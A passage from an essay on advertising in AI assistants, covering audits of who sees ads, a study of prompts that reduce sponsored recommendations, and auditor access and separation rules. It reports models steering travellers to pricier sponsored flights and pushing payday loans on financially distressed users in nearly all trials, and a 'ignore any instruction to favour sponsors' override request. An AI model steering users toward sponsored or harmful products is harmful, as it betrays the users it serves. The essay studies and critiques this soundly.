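The audit can't show what caused the pattern. Advertisers may have targeted some accounts, OpenAI's system may have valued the accounts differently, or the simulated users' conversations may have differed. The audit found no significant link with race, but the researchers warn that their sample was too small to settle the question. Each of the 91 accounts had only one income level, so the large number of conversations makes the income finding look firmer than it is. Real people with low incomes may also ask ChatGPT different things than the simulated users did.

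The advertisements were clearly separate from the answers, which fits OpenAI's account of how they work. But the researchers were measuring who saw advertisements, so they didn't test whether the answers are independent of the advertisements. The audit does show that a university team can run tests on this scale without the company's help.

### Asking for a comparison table

Users can run a small check of their own. *Just Ask for a Table*, published in May 2026, tested ten models with downloadable weights and two old OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The models' instructions nudged them towards sponsored airlines. Each model chose between a sponsored flight costing $1,200 to $1,500 and an unsponsored one costing $500 to $700. The researchers then added one of four short requests to the traveller's message.

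| Request | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | Sponsored flight recommended, two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight at an acceptable time | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

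With the table request, nine of the twelve models never recommended the sponsored flight, and the worst did so 8% of the time. But the table itself may have contributed little, because the request also told the model to pick the cheapest acceptable flight, and a similar instruction without a table worked nearly as well. The researchers did not test a request for a table alone.

In this test, price was also enough to decide which flight was better, and the model had information on both. The runner can't choose a shoe by price alone, because the cheapest may not fit. A table can't include a shoe that a sponsor paid to keep out of the assistant's search results. I would still ask for a table, because a missing price or an empty column is easier to notice there than in a paragraph.

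The paper makes an exception for harmful products. In a separate test, a user described being in financial distress, and the assistant had instructions to promote payday lenders, which offer short-term loans at very high interest. The two OpenAI models promoted the lenders in all 200 trials, and the open models in 958 of 1,000. The paper argues that someone in that position can't shop around, so only safety training by the developer would help.

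This may be right, but the researchers never tested the table request with payday loans. A user who asked for a table of ways to pay an overdue bill might learn about payment plans or a credit union. The figures also count every reply containing words such as "payday loan", including replies that warned against such loans. After reading 30 replies, the researchers put this error below 2%. Even if none of the 30 had this error, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

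### Giving auditors access

A company could make audits much more powerful by letting an independent auditor run its assistant with the commercial influence removed. The auditor would rerun a sample of real questions without any payments or sponsors' instructions and compare the answers, which would directly measure influence as Qiu and Mei define it. The company could also log the products considered, the version of the instructions and any deals in force for each answer, and show the log only to the auditor. Qiu and Mei point out that detecting paid influence on which pages an assistant retrieves requires access to its search index or ranking scores, which outsiders usually don't have. They also want measures that detect omissions, because most current ones check whether statements are true and miss a rival product that was left out.

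One objection to outside checks is that small effects take far more answers to detect than large ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 12% to 13%, an auditor would need about 17,000 answers with the payment and 17,000 without it. For 100 kinds of product, that comes to 3.4 million answers, more than 25 times as many conversations as Lurie and her colleagues ran. The auditor would also have to repeat the work whenever the company updated its model. Outsiders can therefore look for blatant steering in a few markets, but detecting small effects across many products would realistically require the company's cooperation. Across more than a billion users, a one-point shift could still be worth a lot to a sponsor.

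Companies also have reasons for secrecy. Sellers who knew exactly how an assistant ranks products could manipulate it more easily, and rivals could copy the method. A confidential audit addresses most of these concerns, and companies can publish differences in results without revealing everything behind them. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (2026) reports such differences for a model that scores how well advertisements match searches. When the researchers changed only the retailer's name, the average score ranged from 55.8% to 60.7%. They had shifted all the scores by undisclosed amounts to protect proprietary information, which hides the true levels but apparently preserves the gaps between retailers.

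The public would then have to trust the auditor, who may depend on the company for fees. A levy on all AI companies, with a regulator choosing the auditors, would reduce that problem. Outside tests would still be a useful check on the official ones, but they carry legal risks. *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research* (2025) notes that researchers who use fake accounts often hide the fact so that platforms treat them like ordinary users. If a company could identify the auditors, it could give them cleaner answers than it gives everyone else, much as Volkswagen's cars ran cleaner in official tests than on the road. Legal protection for good-faith audits would cost the public very little.

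Personalised answers are the hardest to check, because there may be no standard answer to test. In another part of *Just Ask for a Table*, GPT-3.5 Turbo recommended the sponsored flight 10% to 15% of the time to a traveller with $500, and 88% to 93% of the time to one with $200,000. Raising the site's commission from 1% to 20% changed the rate by at most 7 percentage points. An auditor who invented only one traveller could have concluded that the assistant rarely recommended the sponsored flight or that it nearly always did, depending on how much money that traveller had.

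Auditors therefore need to vary their simulated users, but these will never have a history of years of real conversations. The company could rerun real users' questions with the assistant's memory of each user intact and the payments removed, and give the auditor only the totals. This would test personalised recommendations without exposing anyone's conversations, but it would not show whether the assistant had gradually changed what users wanted, because their saved preferences would already reflect the influence. Researchers would have to follow users over months to detect that, and compare them with people who had used an assistant without the commercial influence.

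### Separating recommendation from promotion

Auditors would have less to check if the people and systems that produce recommendations were separate from those that sell promotion. The Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* describes a range of formats, from separate blocks of advertising to promotion hidden in the answer, and puts OpenAI's approach at the end where advertising is obvious. The separation is meant to keep a company from moving toward hidden promotion when doing so would bring in more money.

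Companies could separate advertising from their AI's answers to different degrees. OpenAI says it already uses separate models and code for the two. A stricter rule would also separate staff, so that nobody who trains the answering model gets a bonus for advertising revenue. The strictest rule would bar a company that gives recommendations from taking money from the sellers it recommends.

Finance has a precedent for outside checks. In 2003, American regulators settled with ten investment banks, some of whose analysts had publicly recommended shares that they disparaged in private. The banks had to separate share research from the business of winning clients, and to pay for independent research for their customers. A similar rule for AI assistants might require a company that sells advertisements to offer a second opinion from an assistant it doesn't control.

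Separation also has drawbacks. The strictest version would remove revenue that helps pay for free assistants, so some people would lose access or get a weaker model. Outsiders can't see whether a company keeps its teams and data apart, so separation would still need audits. Personalisation also makes it harder to separate advertising from recommendations. If a runner clicks on an advertisement for a shoe and then tells ChatGPT that she likes it, the sponsor has influenced her later recommendations even though the advertising system and the assistant never exchanged anything. Separation inside the company also wouldn't stop sellers from planting web pages.

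*Just Ask for a Table* suggests that independent comparison services may help by limiting how much more a sponsor could charge, as they have for air fares. This could work for products that people can compare on price. But comparison services have their own commercial interests, and one of them, BestMoney, appears in SE Ranking's data as an advertiser in ChatGPT.
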